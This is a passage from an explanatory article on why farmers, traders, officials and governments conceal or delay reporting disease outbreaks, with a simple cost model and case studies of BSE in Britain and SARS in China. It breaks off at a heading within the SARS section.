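# Incentives to conceal or delay reporting of outbreaks, pest incursions and AI incidents

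## Who learns of an outbreak first and what reporting costs them

Outbreak reporting passes news about a disease from the person who first notices it to the people who can stop it, and eventually to the public. Most countries keep a list of notifiable diseases, which people must by law report when they suspect or diagnose them. Plant health services run similar systems for pest incursions, which are arrivals of harmful plant pests or diseases in areas where they were absent. More recently, laws in several US states have required AI developers to report events the laws class as critical safety incidents. Developers also learn of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

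Whoever learns of an outbreak often loses by reporting it. After a report of bird flu, the authorities may cull the flock, killing infected or exposed birds to stop the disease from spreading. A country that reports an outbreak may face sanctions, which are trade bans and travel restrictions that others impose on a place known or suspected to have one. The reporter suffers these losses quickly, while much of the benefit goes to people who never learn who gave the warning.

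### The reporting chain

The farmer is usually the first to know of an outbreak of animal disease. Delabouglise, Antoine‐Moussiaux and colleagues (2015), in *The Perceived Value of Passive Animal Health Surveillance*, interviewed farmers, traders, feed sellers and government veterinarians in three Vietnamese provinces about what happens when a flock starts dying. A farmer could treat the birds, destroy them, report them or sell them. Selling had financial advantages. In Hải Dương province, a sick chicken of more than a kilogram still fetched between 33 and 83 percent of the market price. Compensation (called indemnity in the United States) is the payment to an owner for animals or plants destroyed by order. It took from several months to more than a year to arrive, and many farmers had bought their feed on credit that fell due within two to four months.

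The researchers also asked twelve groups of farmers to divide 100 points among their likely responses to a disease that kills more than half a flock within five days. Eleven groups gave no points to reporting it to the veterinary authorities, and the twelfth gave 8. Concealment probably doesn't fully explain these scores, since several poultry diseases kill that fast and the farmers thought they had to report only bird flu.

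Farmers who report disease may fear their neighbours' reaction as well as the financial loss. The National Research Council's *Sustaining Global Surveillance and Response to Emerging Zoonotic Diseases* (2009) reports that smallholders in Indonesia feared both their neighbours' anger and the loss of their own birds, because a report could lead to the culling of every bird within two to five kilometres. In *A Focused Ethnographic Study of Alberta Cattle Veterinarians’ Decision Making*, veterinarians in the Canadian province said that producers dread being known locally as the owner of the affected herd. One participant disagreed, and thought some producers would welcome compensation as a way out of the cattle business.

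The next person to see the animal is often a trader. Atherstone, Galiwango and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of pig trading networks and practices in Uganda*, questioned 63 pig traders at an abattoir in Kampala. All said they could recognise a sick pig, and the signs they listed, such as drooping or reddened ears, fit African swine fever, a viral disease that kills most of the pigs it infects. Yet 58 typically told nobody. By then the trader owns the pig and stands to lose what he paid for it. *Knowledge, Perception, and Practices Concerning African Swine Fever* reports that in Nigeria, participants in seven trader discussion groups, 87 percent of those held, said they had sold pigs they suspected of having the disease.

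For human disease, the reporting chain starts with a health worker or doctor, who may risk a job rather than a flock. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 field epidemiologists, who investigate outbreaks on the ground, and interviewed 16 of them. One interviewee described an outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral fever, and believed the province would not let the news go further up because a new disease there would make trouble for the head of the provincial hospital. Doctors sometimes got around such a block through someone they knew at the health ministry. Another interviewee had investigated cholera in a municipality that did not want to declare an outbreak because it depended on tourism.

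Local officials may also avoid reporting to protect their budgets. In the Vietnamese provinces, provincial and district governments paid for most disease control, and four government veterinarians in Hải Dương suggested that helping farmers informally, without an official report, could save this money. The ministry does not learn of outbreaks handled this way.

A ministry that reports an outbreak risks harming trade, tourism and the government's reputation. A US ban on Canadian beef after a case of BSE, or mad cow disease, in May 2003 cost the Canadian industry $1 billion, according to the National Research Council. A government can also rename a disease, which is less conspicuous than denying the outbreak outright. The same volume reports that official accounts in India referred to cholera as gastroenteritis, and that several Caribbean countries with tourist industries passed off dengue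 as a nonspecific "viral fever".

The next level above the ministry is the World Health Organization (WHO). Under a treaty called the International Health Regulations (IHR), a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its designated contact office learning of a potential international emergency. Talwar and colleagues heard that some governments prefer to start their response first, and one interviewee said the letter to WHO takes one or two weeks. WHO also risks its reputation when it decides whether to raise an alarm. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)* recounts that critics accused WHO of spreading unnecessary fear when it declared an emergency over swine flu in 2009, and that later reviews of the 2014 Ebola epidemic concluded that a faster, better coordinated response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths.

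The public usually learns of an outbreak last. Officials have a legitimate reason to hesitate before issuing a warning, because it can be wrong. In 2008 US agencies blamed raw tomatoes for a *Salmonella* outbreak and withdrew the warning about six weeks later, when the source turned out to be peppers. The National Research Council cites an industry estimate that tomato growers and sellers lost more than $100 million. Sometimes the public knows before the ministry does. Informal surveillance, also known as event-based surveillance, makes use of this by detecting outbreaks from news, rumours, clinicians' messages and online data.

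### Three causes of delay

Detection delay is the time from the start of an outbreak, incursion or incident until someone recognises it. Reporting delay is the time from that recognition until someone tells the authority or party that could act. Communication delay is the time from the start of the outbreak until the public is told, so it includes the detection delay.

A late warning can have any of three causes, and they call for different remedies.

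An outbreak can go unreported because nobody has noticed it. Cattle, for example, can pass on foot-and-mouth disease before they look ill. In the simulations in *Epidemiologic consequences of preclinical transmission of foot-and-mouth disease virus in cattle*, each additional day of this hidden spread meant more infected cattle and a longer outbreak. Penalties or rewards would not have made farmers report on those days, because they did not yet know their cattle were infected.

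**Some people notice an outbreak but cannot confirm or report it.** *Community engagement strengthens pig disease knowledge and passive surveillance in Timor-Leste* reports that, according to technicians, many farmers did not know whom to contact. When field teams took samples, the laboratory often never returned a result, and farmers lost faith in reporting. In a survey by Talwar and colleagues, half of the epidemiologists said staff shortages had a high impact on reporting, and 48 percent said the same of a lack of laboratory resources. One interviewee described colleagues who each ran three to six health programmes alone.

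Concealment means withholding what one knows or strongly suspects, as distinct from not having noticed. A clear case is a smallholder in northern Uganda, quoted in *Limitations and opportunities of smallholders’ practical knowledge*, who had heard on the radio that farmers should report African swine fever to the district veterinary officer but was reluctant to do so for fear of an order to cull all the animals.

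In the Asia-Pacific survey, 43 percent of respondents said fear of punishment or blame had a high impact, 39 percent said the same of pressure not to report, and 36 percent of fear of economic damage. These reasons for not reporting scored only a little below the shortages. The respondents were 56 volunteers, many of them from Bangladesh, India and Cambodia, so the ranking could easily be different elsewhere. Most of the few respondents from high-income countries thought economic fears had no impact.

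The causes of a late report are hard to separate afterwards, because they all lead to the same late date. For example, *Evidence for the presence of African swine fever virus* reports finding the virus in apparently healthy pigs in western Kenya at a time when the country had no official outbreak. The infection may have caused no symptoms, or farmers may have been sending diseased pigs to illegal slaughter, and the samples could not show which.

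Several causes can also operate in the same outbreak. *A Meta-Population Model of Potential Foot-and-Mouth Disease Transmission, Clinical Manifestation, and Detection* cites a review by McLaws and Ribble of foot-and-mouth outbreaks from 1992 to 2003 in places normally free of the disease. The review attributes late detection to misdiagnosis, mild signs, slow laboratory confirmation and deliberate underreporting by farmers. *Control of paratuberculosis*, a review of a chronic gut disease of cattle and other ruminants, reports that underreporting was the suspected norm in 26 of the 35 countries where the disease was notifiable. The most common explanation was that farmers or vets did not know the signs, followed by fear of quarantine or other official action.

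The people involved also have an interest in how a delay is explained. An official who held back a suspicion has good reason to blame a slow laboratory later, and that will sound plausible in a country with poor laboratories. When five East and Southeast Asian countries declared bird flu within 17 days of each other in January 2004, the National Research Council judged the timing "epidemiologically highly unlikely". It attributed the delay partly to weak diagnostics and partly to political pressure, but did not say how much each contributed.

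Ignorance can also be a choice. The same volume argues that countries that fear sanctions are likely to spend less on surveillance. A ministry cannot be caught hiding a test result if it never paid for the test. In the records, this looks like a lack of capacity, though the motive is the same as for concealment.

### What a delay costs

If cases double every T days, a delay of t days multiplies them by 2 to the power t/T. With a doubling time of 7 days, a 21-day delay allows three doublings, so the authorities face 80 cases instead of 10. With a doubling time of 3.5 days, they would face 640.

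This curve is a fair guide to the early phase of an outbreak, but not for long after that. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* uses a model to estimate that control measures would have averted 57 percent of confirmed cases if they had started one week earlier, and 93 percent if they had started three weeks earlier. Simple doubling every 7 days would give 50 and 87.5 percent, so the model's figures correspond to a doubling time of a little under six days.

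The multiplication matters because a threat can be contained at acceptable cost only for a limited period, called the response window. Vets can trace ten infected farms and cull their animals in a few days, but with eighty they run short of people, and the disease spreads while farms wait. *Simulation of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Spread and Effects of Mitigation Strategies* (Conrady, Mortensen and colleagues, 2023) includes such limits on staff and equipment in a model of Denmark in which the virus spreads undetected for 21 days. Extra measures such as vaccination or wider culling brought no significant benefit over the basic strategy, but the time of detection significantly changed the course of the epidemic.

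In the US cattle simulations in *Animal disease traceability*, outbreaks detected on day 8 were smaller than those detected on day 14 or 21, but many stayed small even when detected late. Someone who kept quiet about one of those would have escaped the consequences, and may well have concluded that it was safe to do so again.

### The reporter's sum

In simple terms, the reporter is choosing between the cost of reporting and the expected cost of silence. Reporting brings a loss L (the culled herd, the closed market) and some help H in return, so it costs L − H. If the reporter stays silent, the outbreak comes to light anyway with probability q, and the reporter then suffers the loss L plus a penalty P for having hidden it. Whether or not it comes to light, the disease has had more time to spread, and D is the reporter's own share of that extra damage. The expected cost of silence is therefore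 q(L + P) + D.

Take L = 100, H = 20, q = 0.5, P = 40 and D = 5. These numbers are purely illustrative; nobody has measured them. Reporting costs 100 − 20 = 80. Silence costs 0.5 × 140 + 5 = 75. A reporter who looks only at his own costs stays silent, by a narrow margin, and a modest change in any one of several terms reverses the choice:

| Change from the base case | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Choice |
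|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 75 | Stay silent |
| Help H rises to 30 | 70 | 75 | Report |
| Chance of exposure q rises to 0.6 | 80 | 89 | Report |
| Loss L falls to 80 | 60 | 65 | Report |
| Penalty P rises to 60 | 80 | 85 | Report |

Rearranged, the condition for reporting is (1 − q)L < H + qP + D. The left side is the loss that someone can expect to avoid by staying silent. The penalty P is multiplied by q, so threatening people with it does little when discovery is unlikely. At q = 0.1, with the other numbers unchanged, P would have to exceed 650 for reporting to be the better choice. This may partly explain why only 11 of the 56 epidemiologists in the Asia-Pacific survey thought that punishing people who fail to report had a high impact.

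*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) explains that a government that reports an outbreak can face trade and travel restrictions but can also receive medical assistance and vaccines. The National Research Council thought this assistance was often several orders of magnitude smaller than the cost of sanctions. Governments also draw conclusions from whether others report, which economists model as signalling.

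Policy can change each term. Compensation reduces the net loss from reporting, but generous payment risks moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. A safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report promptly from some or all penalties, lowers L when part of the loss comes from fines or legal liability. Informal surveillance raises q.

Real decisions are more complicated than this calculation. A farmer with dying chickens does not know q, and often does not know whether the disease is bird flu. He can also sell the birds, which recovers part of their value and may reduce his D to almost zero.

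The comparison leaves out harm to other people. If silence in the base case allowed the disease to reach the neighbouring farms and cost them 1,000, the two figures would still be 80 and 75. This omission matters when a farmer sells quickly, because the sale can spread the disease. *Poultry farmer response to disease outbreaks in smallholder farming systems* followed 53 small chicken farms in southern Vietnam and found that, for flocks of 16 birds or fewer raised for meat, the probability of harvest was 56 percent higher in a month with an outbreak, and 214 percent higher if birds died suddenly. Those birds went to markets and trading networks. For pigs, the model in *Small-scale pig farmers’ behavior, silent release of African swine fever virus* shows that when a small farm sells off its herd after noticing a first case, infected animals will very probably enter the trade, and the buyer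 has no way of knowing that they are infected.

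## BSE in Britain, 1986 to 2000

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) is a fatal cattle disease that leaves the brain full of microscopic holes. Typically about five years after infection, the animal becomes nervous, starts to stagger and eventually cannot stand. The cause is a prion, a misfolded protein that survives ordinary cooking. In Britain the disease spread when farmers fed their cattle meat and bone meal, a protein supplement that renderers made from carcasses and slaughterhouse waste. People who ate infected tissue could develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which is also fatal.

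The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF), which led the response, had to both promote farming and the food trade and protect consumers. These duties rarely conflict while food is safe. But with BSE, the officials who would first learn of a danger to consumers worked for the department that farmers would blame if the beef market collapsed.

Most of what is known about their conduct comes from the BSE Inquiry (2000), often called the Phillips Inquiry after its chairman, the judge Lord Phillips. The government set it up in January 1998, and it worked for 30 months and published 16 volumes. Its members were asked to judge the official response only up to 20 March 1996, and by what was known at the time. This partly explains why some of the verdicts are milder than a reader who knows the outcome would expect.

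### A new disease and an embargo

Carol Richardson, a junior pathologist at the ministry's Central Veterinary Laboratory, saw the damage characteristic of BSE in a cow's brain in September 1985. The laboratory did not recognise a new disease until November 1986, when it had more cases. This 14-month gap was a delay in detection, and nothing suggests that anyone was hiding anything.

In December 1986 the head of pathology, Raymond Bradley, warned his superiors that a cattle version of scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, would have severe repercussions for exports and possibly for humans. He marked the memo confidential for those reasons. Through the first half of 1987 the laboratory's managers restricted what staff could tell outsiders about the disease. According to Times Higher Education's *Bad news travelled too slowly*, many leading experts on cattle disease and neuropathology heard of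 it only through informal channels, and the news took 21 months to reach the government's chief veterinary epidemiologist. The laboratory had not yet recognised the disease for about 14 of those months, and the remaining seven were a reporting delay within a single organisation.

The embargo also slowed detection. A vet in private practice who did not know that a new disease existed had no reason to send a staggering cow's brain to the laboratory. The laboratory therefore received fewer cases and knew less about how far BSE had spread, which made it easier to argue that there was too little information to publish.

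Ministers heard of BSE in June 1987. The Herald's *Officials feared public alarm about BSE* quotes a memo that J. C. Suich, head of the ministry's Animal Health Division, wrote soon afterwards to the junior minister Donald Thompson. Suich feared that publicity could lead other countries to ban imports of British cattle, semen and embryos. The only action he recommended was trying to keep publicity "well-informed and not unduly alarmist". His officials wanted to acknowledge the disease and stress that the ministry was investigating it thoroughly. The first scientific description appeared in October 1987, almost a year after the laboratory had recognised BSE.

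### The feed ban and the offal ban

By December 1987, about six months after taking on the case, the epidemiologist John Wilesmith had concluded that meat and bone meal was the likely source. The ministry made BSE a notifiable disease in June 1988 and banned the feeding of ruminant protein to cattle and sheep from July. In August it began destroying sick cattle and compensating their owners, at a rate it later raised.

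The feed ban eventually ended the epidemic, but contaminated feed kept reaching cattle for years. The ministry gave the trade about five weeks to clear its stocks, and some farmers kept using the feed they had. Feed mills could still put cattle protein into pig and poultry feed, and traces of it got into cattle feed made on the same machinery. Officials had assumed that such traces were harmless. An experiment showed that a cow could catch BSE by eating one gram of infected brain, but its first results came only in 1994. More than 40,000 cattle born after the ban developed the disease.

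A second ban protected people directly by requiring slaughterhouses in England and Wales, from November 1989, to remove the brain, spinal cord and certain other organs from cattle and keep them out of human food. This went beyond what the government's scientific advisers had asked for. But the ministry presented the ban as an extra precaution against a risk that hardly existed, and slaughterhouse workers and inspectors treated it that way. In 1995, government vets making unannounced visits to slaughterhouses found pieces of spinal cord still attached to some carcasses.

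The BSE Inquiry found that nobody had told the public, or the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions, that BSE might be a risk to humans. Failing to tell the second group probably did more damage, because a worker who splits hundreds of carcasses a day will take more care to remove the last few centimetres of spinal cord if he knows that they might kill someone.

### How "remote" lost its conditions

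The advisers were a working party of four scientists under the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, and none of the four had specialised in diseases like BSE. They reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. In the next sentence, they warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong.

The assessment relied mainly on an analogy with scrapie. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for some two centuries without apparent harm, and BSE looked like scrapie in cattle. No experiment had shown that BSE would behave the same way, and none could have by 1989. The working party made a reasonable guess and stated what would follow if the guess was wrong.

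The government's first response, recorded in Hansard, the official report of proceedings in Parliament, was fairly balanced. It said the risk of catching BSE from medicines would "appear remote", but added that manufacturers would get new guidance as a precaution. Over the following years, ministers and officials quoted the judgement without its caveat, as though scientists had investigated the danger and found it negligible. They kept doing so after May 1990, when a pet cat died of a similar disease. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the death was evidence that BSE might infect species that scrapie did not, which weakened the analogy between the two diseases.

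Some of the softening began with the scientists, so a minister could quote their advice accurately and still mislead people. The Independent's *Public misled over BSE* quotes the inquiry's recommendation that an advisory committee should not "water down its formulated assessment of risk" for fear of alarming the public, and reports that the inquiry found this had happened repeatedly.

### Reassurance, 1990 to 1996

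In the same month as the cat's death, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The government's Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, said everyone could eat beef safely. His successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, gave a similar assurance in 1993. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003), a commentary on the inquiry, notes that both men were criticised for giving the impression that eating beef carried no risk.

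The beef industry's Meat and Livestock Commission, a promotional body funded by a levy on farmers and slaughterhouses, made statements in 1990 that exaggerated the safety of beef and suggested that the existing precautions had been unnecessary, according to Driver (2000), in *BSE*. The inquiry also criticised the commission's director-general, Colin Maclean, over a 1995 advertising campaign that replaced accuracy with hyperbole.

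By then the ministry and the Department of Health relied heavily on a standing committee of scientists, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC). According to the same commentary, the two departments had virtually delegated policy to it. Its chairman, John Pattison, wrote a letter expressing "a high degree of confidence" that beef in the shops was safe, because the committee's precautions were in place. The scientists were now vouching for measures they had recommended, some of which slaughterhouses were not carrying out properly.

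In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk" from eating beef. On 20 March 1996 he told Parliament that ten young people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. The European Union banned exports of British beef within a week.

The BSE Inquiry concluded that scientists had identified the new disease, variant CJD, and its probable link to BSE as early as was reasonably possible. By October 2000 more than 80 people had died of it or were thought to be dying, and the eventual British death toll was 178. Many of them had probably eaten infected meat in the 1980s, before anyone could have warned them.

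### Did the ministry serve the producers?

The inquiry criticised officials' reassurances to the public, but found that the government did not lie and that leaning towards producers to the detriment of consumers "was not MAFF's policy". In the inquiry's account, officials reassured the public because they believed the risk was remote. Press coverage of the inquiry nevertheless encouraged the popular view that the ministry protected farmers at the expense of consumers. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* described a policy of "sedation" that aimed to prevent panic and protect beef exports.

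The charge that the ministry put the beef trade first fits 1987 best. Bradley and Suich both wrote memos that raised worries about exports, and the embargo followed the first of them. The charge fits later years less well, because the feed ban took a market away from renderers and the offal ban, which the Southwood working party had not asked for, imposed work and expense on slaughterhouses. These measures do not settle the matter, since a ministry devoted to the beef trade might also want precautions that keep customers confident. The Department of Health's conduct is harder to explain this way, because it had no farmers to look after and its Chief Medical Officers still gave much the same assurances as the ministry.

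The inquiry's verdict is also limited because it concerns policy. A department can have no policy of favouring producers and still employ people who meet farmers every week, hear about the cost of each proposed measure, and rarely meet anyone representing people who might later fall ill. Such people may sincerely come to believe that the risk is small. The inquiry thought the officials' belief was sincere, writing that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen" (quoted in The Independent). Nobody can tell from the documents whether they would have believed this as readily if beef had been a minor industry.

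On balance, the evidence suggests that officials concealed information about BSE in the first half of 1987, at least partly to protect trade. It suggests they acted less deliberately from 1989 to 1996, when they held a convenient belief and did too little to test it.

### The officials' defence

The BSE Inquiry described the government as preoccupied with preventing an alarmist public over-reaction to BSE. Britain had recently had scares over both food and vaccines. In December 1988, two months before the Southwood report, a junior health minister said that most British egg production was infected with salmonella. Egg sales collapsed within days and she resigned. In the 1970s, alarm about the whooping cough vaccine had cut uptake from around 80 percent of children to around 30 percent, and large epidemics of whooping cough followed.

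Manufacturers used cattle material to make some vaccines. If a warning about BSE had led parents to refuse these vaccines over a risk that might not exist, children could have died of measles or whooping cough. An official who kept quiet for this reason was protecting people, whether or not farmers also stood to lose money.

Foreign governments were also unlikely to limit their bans to match a carefully qualified statement. A warning is hard to take back, as the American tomato growers found in 2008.

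The defence is that officials who thought the risk was remote could weigh the possible harms in good faith and decide to reassure the public. Suppose a reassurance that turns out to be wrong does ten times as much harm as an early scare, because people have gone on eating infected meat and afterwards stop trusting the government. Reassurance then has the lower expected harm as long as the chance of being wrong is below one in ten.

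The weak point in this calculation is the probability, which officials based on the scrapie analogy and did not revise enough when the cat died. The calculation also omits the options between alarm and reassurance. The government could have said that beef was probably safe but that nobody yet knew for certain, which was why slaughterhouses had to remove the offal. Officials doubted that the public would take such a message calmly. They may have been right, but they never tried it, and the BSE Inquiry concluded that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake. When the announcement came in March 1996, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in both beef and official statements about risk.

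### Scientific uncertainty as cover

The BSE record contains many statements that there was no evidence of a risk to humans. Such a statement can be true when a good search has found nothing, but also when nobody has searched.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a cattle disease can harm people. Researchers run a study that would detect the harm 80 percent of the time if it existed, and that never gives a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2 percent. It stays at 10 percent if nobody runs the study, or if the study could not have detected the harm. Early monitoring for human harm from BSE was roughly like this last case. A unit in Edinburgh began monitoring Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in 1990, but vCJD takes so long to develop that the first known patients fell ill only around 1994, so for several years the unit could not have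 detected any harm, however dangerous beef was.

People can use uncertainty as an excuse to avoid a warning or measure that they dislike for other reasons. This is safer for them than lying, because the uncertainty is real and nobody can later disprove what they said. They also tend to apply it selectively, for example by demanding proof of danger before warning the public but no proof of safety before reassuring it. The inquiry's response, as quoted in The Independent, was that "uncertainty can justify action".

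Honest uncertainty and cover sound alike, so an outsider has to look at conduct:

- **Did anyone order the test that would decide the matter?** People who really want to know will pay to find out. The British government did fund monitoring of human cases and experiments on whether BSE could pass between species. It was slower to find out how little infected feed could make a cow ill, although the feed ban depended on the answer.
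- **Did they share the data?** An honest investigator has reason to want other experts to look. The 1987 embargo fails this test clearly, since specialists in scrapie and related diseases were the people most likely to help.
- **Did precautions match private worry?** If officials are alarmed in their memos and calm in public, they are probably using uncertainty as cover. In 1987 there was such a gap. After 1989 private and public views were mostly the same, and both were too confident.

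The third sign is the most informative, but outsiders can seldom use it in time. The public learned what Bradley and Suich had written only because an inquiry obtained their memos a decade later. Journalists and foreign governments can, however, ask at once whether a ministry has ordered a test or released its data.

### Splitting the ministry

The government separated the ministry's two duties in April 2000, six months before the inquiry's report, by opening the Food Standards Agency to take over food safety. The agency answers to Parliament through health ministers and is allowed to publish the advice it gives to government. In June 2001, after a large epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, the government abolished the agriculture ministry and moved its remaining work to a new Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs.

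There is little evidence on whether separating food safety from farming works. No comparable country kept its old arrangement while facing the same disease, and BSE cases were already falling steeply when the Food Standards Agency opened. The agency's handling of a possible risk from sheep was encouraging. It told consumers that BSE in sheep was a theoretical possibility but did not advise them to stop eating lamb, the kind of qualified statement that officials had avoided in 1990. The agency's power to publish its own advice may matter more here than its separation from farming.

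A split also means that information has to pass between separate bodies. The departments of agriculture and health were already separate during the BSE years, and the 2003 commentary describes rivalry between them. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2001), the agriculture minister Nick Brown cited the inquiry's finding that poor communication between departments had delayed action, though he did so to criticise the previous government, a political opponent. A similar problem arose after 2010, when ministers moved responsibility for most food labelling in England away from the agency. Irish inspectors discovered in January 2013 that beefburgers on sale in Britain and Ireland contained horsemeat, and the National Audit Office later criticised the confusion that the divided responsibilities had caused.

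The reform also did not change where reports of a new cattle disease would first arrive. The department that represents farming in government still runs the Weybridge laboratory where Richardson examined her slides, so its officials would still be among the first to learn of one.

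## SARS in China, 2002 to 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, which probably reached people from wild animals sold as food in southern China. The virus spreads mainly through close contact and often infects hospital staff. Between November 2002 and July 2003, about 8,400 people worldwide caught SARS and more than 800 died. About 5,300 of the patients were in mainland China.

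Chinese law made a new infectious disease a state secret until the health ministry announced it, whereas in Britain laboratory managers had kept BSE quiet by restricting what their own staff could say. *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (Institute of Medicine, 2004), by the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, reconstructs the official response, largely from Chinese state media and reports by John Pomfret, the Washington Post's correspondent in China.

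### From Foshan to the first announcement

The earliest known patient was a village leader in Foshan, Guangdong province, who fell ill on 16 November 2002. *Epidemiologic Clues to SARS Origin in China* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2004) reports that investigators found him only when they later searched for early cases. They counted 3 people who fell ill in November and 19 in December, in a province of 85 million.

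In December a sick restaurant chef went home to the city of Heyuan. He infected six hospital workers there and the doctor who rode with him in the ambulance to Guangzhou, the provincial capital. Pneumonia among the staff of one hospital is much harder to overlook than a few scattered cases. On 2 January health experts went to Heyuan and concluded that a virus was responsible.

The people of Heyuan had also heard about the illness and rushed to buy antibiotics. Government-controlled newspapers told them that the unknown virus was a rumour. *Information Control and Self-Censorship in the PRC and the Spread of SARS* (2003), a paper from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), quotes official claims that "there is no epidemic" and that changes in the weather had weakened people's immune systems.

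The health ministry's first team reached Guangzhou on 20 January. A joint team of national and provincial experts then investigated an outbreak in another city, Zhongshan, and sent the provincial health bureau a report on 27 January. The report was "top secret", and for three days nobody with the clearance to open it was available. When someone read it, the bureau sent a bulletin to the province's hospitals, but most health workers had left for the New Year holiday. This story is in most accounts of SARS and seems to come from Pomfret's unnamed medical informants.

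On 3 February the province ordered hospitals to report every case immediately. Five days later people in Guangzhou began texting each other about a "deadly flu". On 11 February, 87 days after the man in Foshan fell ill, provincial officials reported 305 cases at a press conference, while the city government announced that the illness was "comprehensively" under control.

### Beijing in March and April

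Guangdong's newspapers covered the outbreak fairly freely for about a week. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *SARS and the Chinese Media*, one weekly gave it eight pages, and some reports questioned how the government had handled it. The provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage on 23 February. In March the central government banned all negative news during the National People's Congress, the national legislature's annual session, which installed a new government that year.

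By then SARS had left the province. An infected doctor from Guangzhou had travelled to Hong Kong in February, and other travellers carried the virus from there to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. On 2 March, Beijing's first known patient entered a military hospital whose doctors had little information about the disease. Within days, staff at the capital's military hospitals were briefed on the dangers of SARS and told not to publicise it in case it disturbed the Congress.

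WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. A team of its experts arrived in China later that month at the ministry's invitation, but could not enter Guangdong until early April or inspect Beijing's military hospitals until 9 April. ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* reports that during some of WHO's hospital visits, patients were driven around the city in taxis and buses so that the visitors would not see them.

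On 2 April WHO advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, the first such advice in its 55-year history. In response, the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, held a press conference where he promised that China was safe and said Beijing had had 12 cases and 3 deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon from a military hospital, knew from colleagues that a single hospital was treating 60 patients and that 7 had died. He wrote to two television stations, which did nothing. Time magazine obtained his letter and published the story on its website on 9 April.

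On 17 April the party's top leaders warned officials against covering up cases. On 20 April they removed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, and the authorities admitted to hundreds more cases in the capital, seven weeks after the first patient entered hospital there. Henk Bekedam, the head of WHO's Beijing office, said, "Beijing lost the entire month of March in the fight against SARS."

### The state-secrets rule

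The regulations implementing China's state secrets law made any occurrence of an infectious disease secret until the health ministry, or a body it authorised, announced it. Accounts of the rule differ in detail. ChinaFile dates it to 1996 and says it covered infectious diseases of the "highest level", while CECC cites provisions from 1991 and says only that they could be interpreted as covering SARS.

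A doctor in Guangdong would have found it no easier to tell whether the state secrets rule applied. Chinese criminal law punished even negligent disclosure of a state secret, so it was safest to assume that the rule applied. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC) thinks that many people who kept quiet that winter remembered Wan Yanhai. The authorities had detained him for almost a month in 2002 after he disclosed a government report on AIDS, and released him when he signed a confession that he had revealed state secrets.

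The rule also stopped Guangdong's officials from discussing the January report with other provinces and kept the report from Hong Kong's health authorities. The ministry informed WHO and the provincial health bureaus of the outbreak around 7 February, but hospitals got no national bulletin on preventing its spread until 3 April.

China's 1989 infectious disease law should have encouraged reporting, but its list of notifiable diseases did not include atypical pneumonia, as doctors then called SARS. Local officials therefore had no legal duty to report it. A provincial government could announce an epidemic only with the ministry's authorisation. Doctors thus risked prison if they spoke out and faced no penalty if they stayed silent.

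### Promotion and stability

Chinese officials' careers depended on their superiors, who judged them largely by economic growth and social stability. An outbreak threatened both. Huang argues that officials at every level altered the information they passed upwards because they feared that bad news from their area would hurt their chances of promotion. Beijing's city government hid the scale of its outbreak from the party leadership until April. On 2 April, the premier, Wen Jiabao, chaired a meeting on SARS which, based on the health ministry's briefing, declared that the disease had "already been brought under effective control".

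The outbreak coincided with a change of political leadership, which made this worse because few officials wanted to begin a new post with an epidemic. The party had chosen new leaders in November 2002, Guangdong's new provincial government took office on 20 January 2003, and the national government changed in March.

Huang concedes that officials in any country would feel this conflict between health and the economy. He thinks Chinese officials could deceive their superiors more easily because no independent citizens' groups could check what they reported. This deception can explain the central leaders' complacent statement of 2 April, but not the ban on negative news in March, which was their own decision.

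### Army hospitals and the undercount

The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals, and these had admitted many of the SARS patients. Until mid-April they kept their figures from the health ministry, which could not compel them to report. The ministry had little more power over the city government, which controlled the local health bureau's staff and money and had refused the ministry's help. Huang points out that the health minister did not sit in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. In practice, his ministry's instructions were mostly guidance that a provincial government could ignore.

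Zhang may therefore not have had a complete count when he gave his figures. He had less excuse for assuring the world that Beijing was safe because, according to Jiang, the ministry had told hospital officials in March that the city had cases and that they must not publicise what they knew.

### The Chlamydia announcement

On 18 February the chief virologist of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that *Chlamydia*, a type of bacteria, caused the disease. He had examined two samples. The news was reassuring because antibiotics normally cure such infections.

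Doctors in Guangdong had reason to doubt that *Chlamydia* was the cause. Their patients were not recovering on antibiotics, and the province's case definition already listed failure to respond to antibiotics within 72 hours as a sign of the disease. The virologist may still have been sincere, because very sick patients can carry more than one microbe, and *Chlamydia* was found in tissue from people who had died.

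The larger problem was that other scientists could not easily correct him, because only the national CDC could legally hold samples of the virus. Researchers from other institutes who travelled to Guangdong for samples came back without any. Enserink (2003) reported in Science that researchers at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences in Beijing were the first to isolate the SARS virus, but kept this to themselves because it contradicted the official explanation. Foreign laboratories identified the coronavirus in late March.

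### Weak laboratories and real confusion

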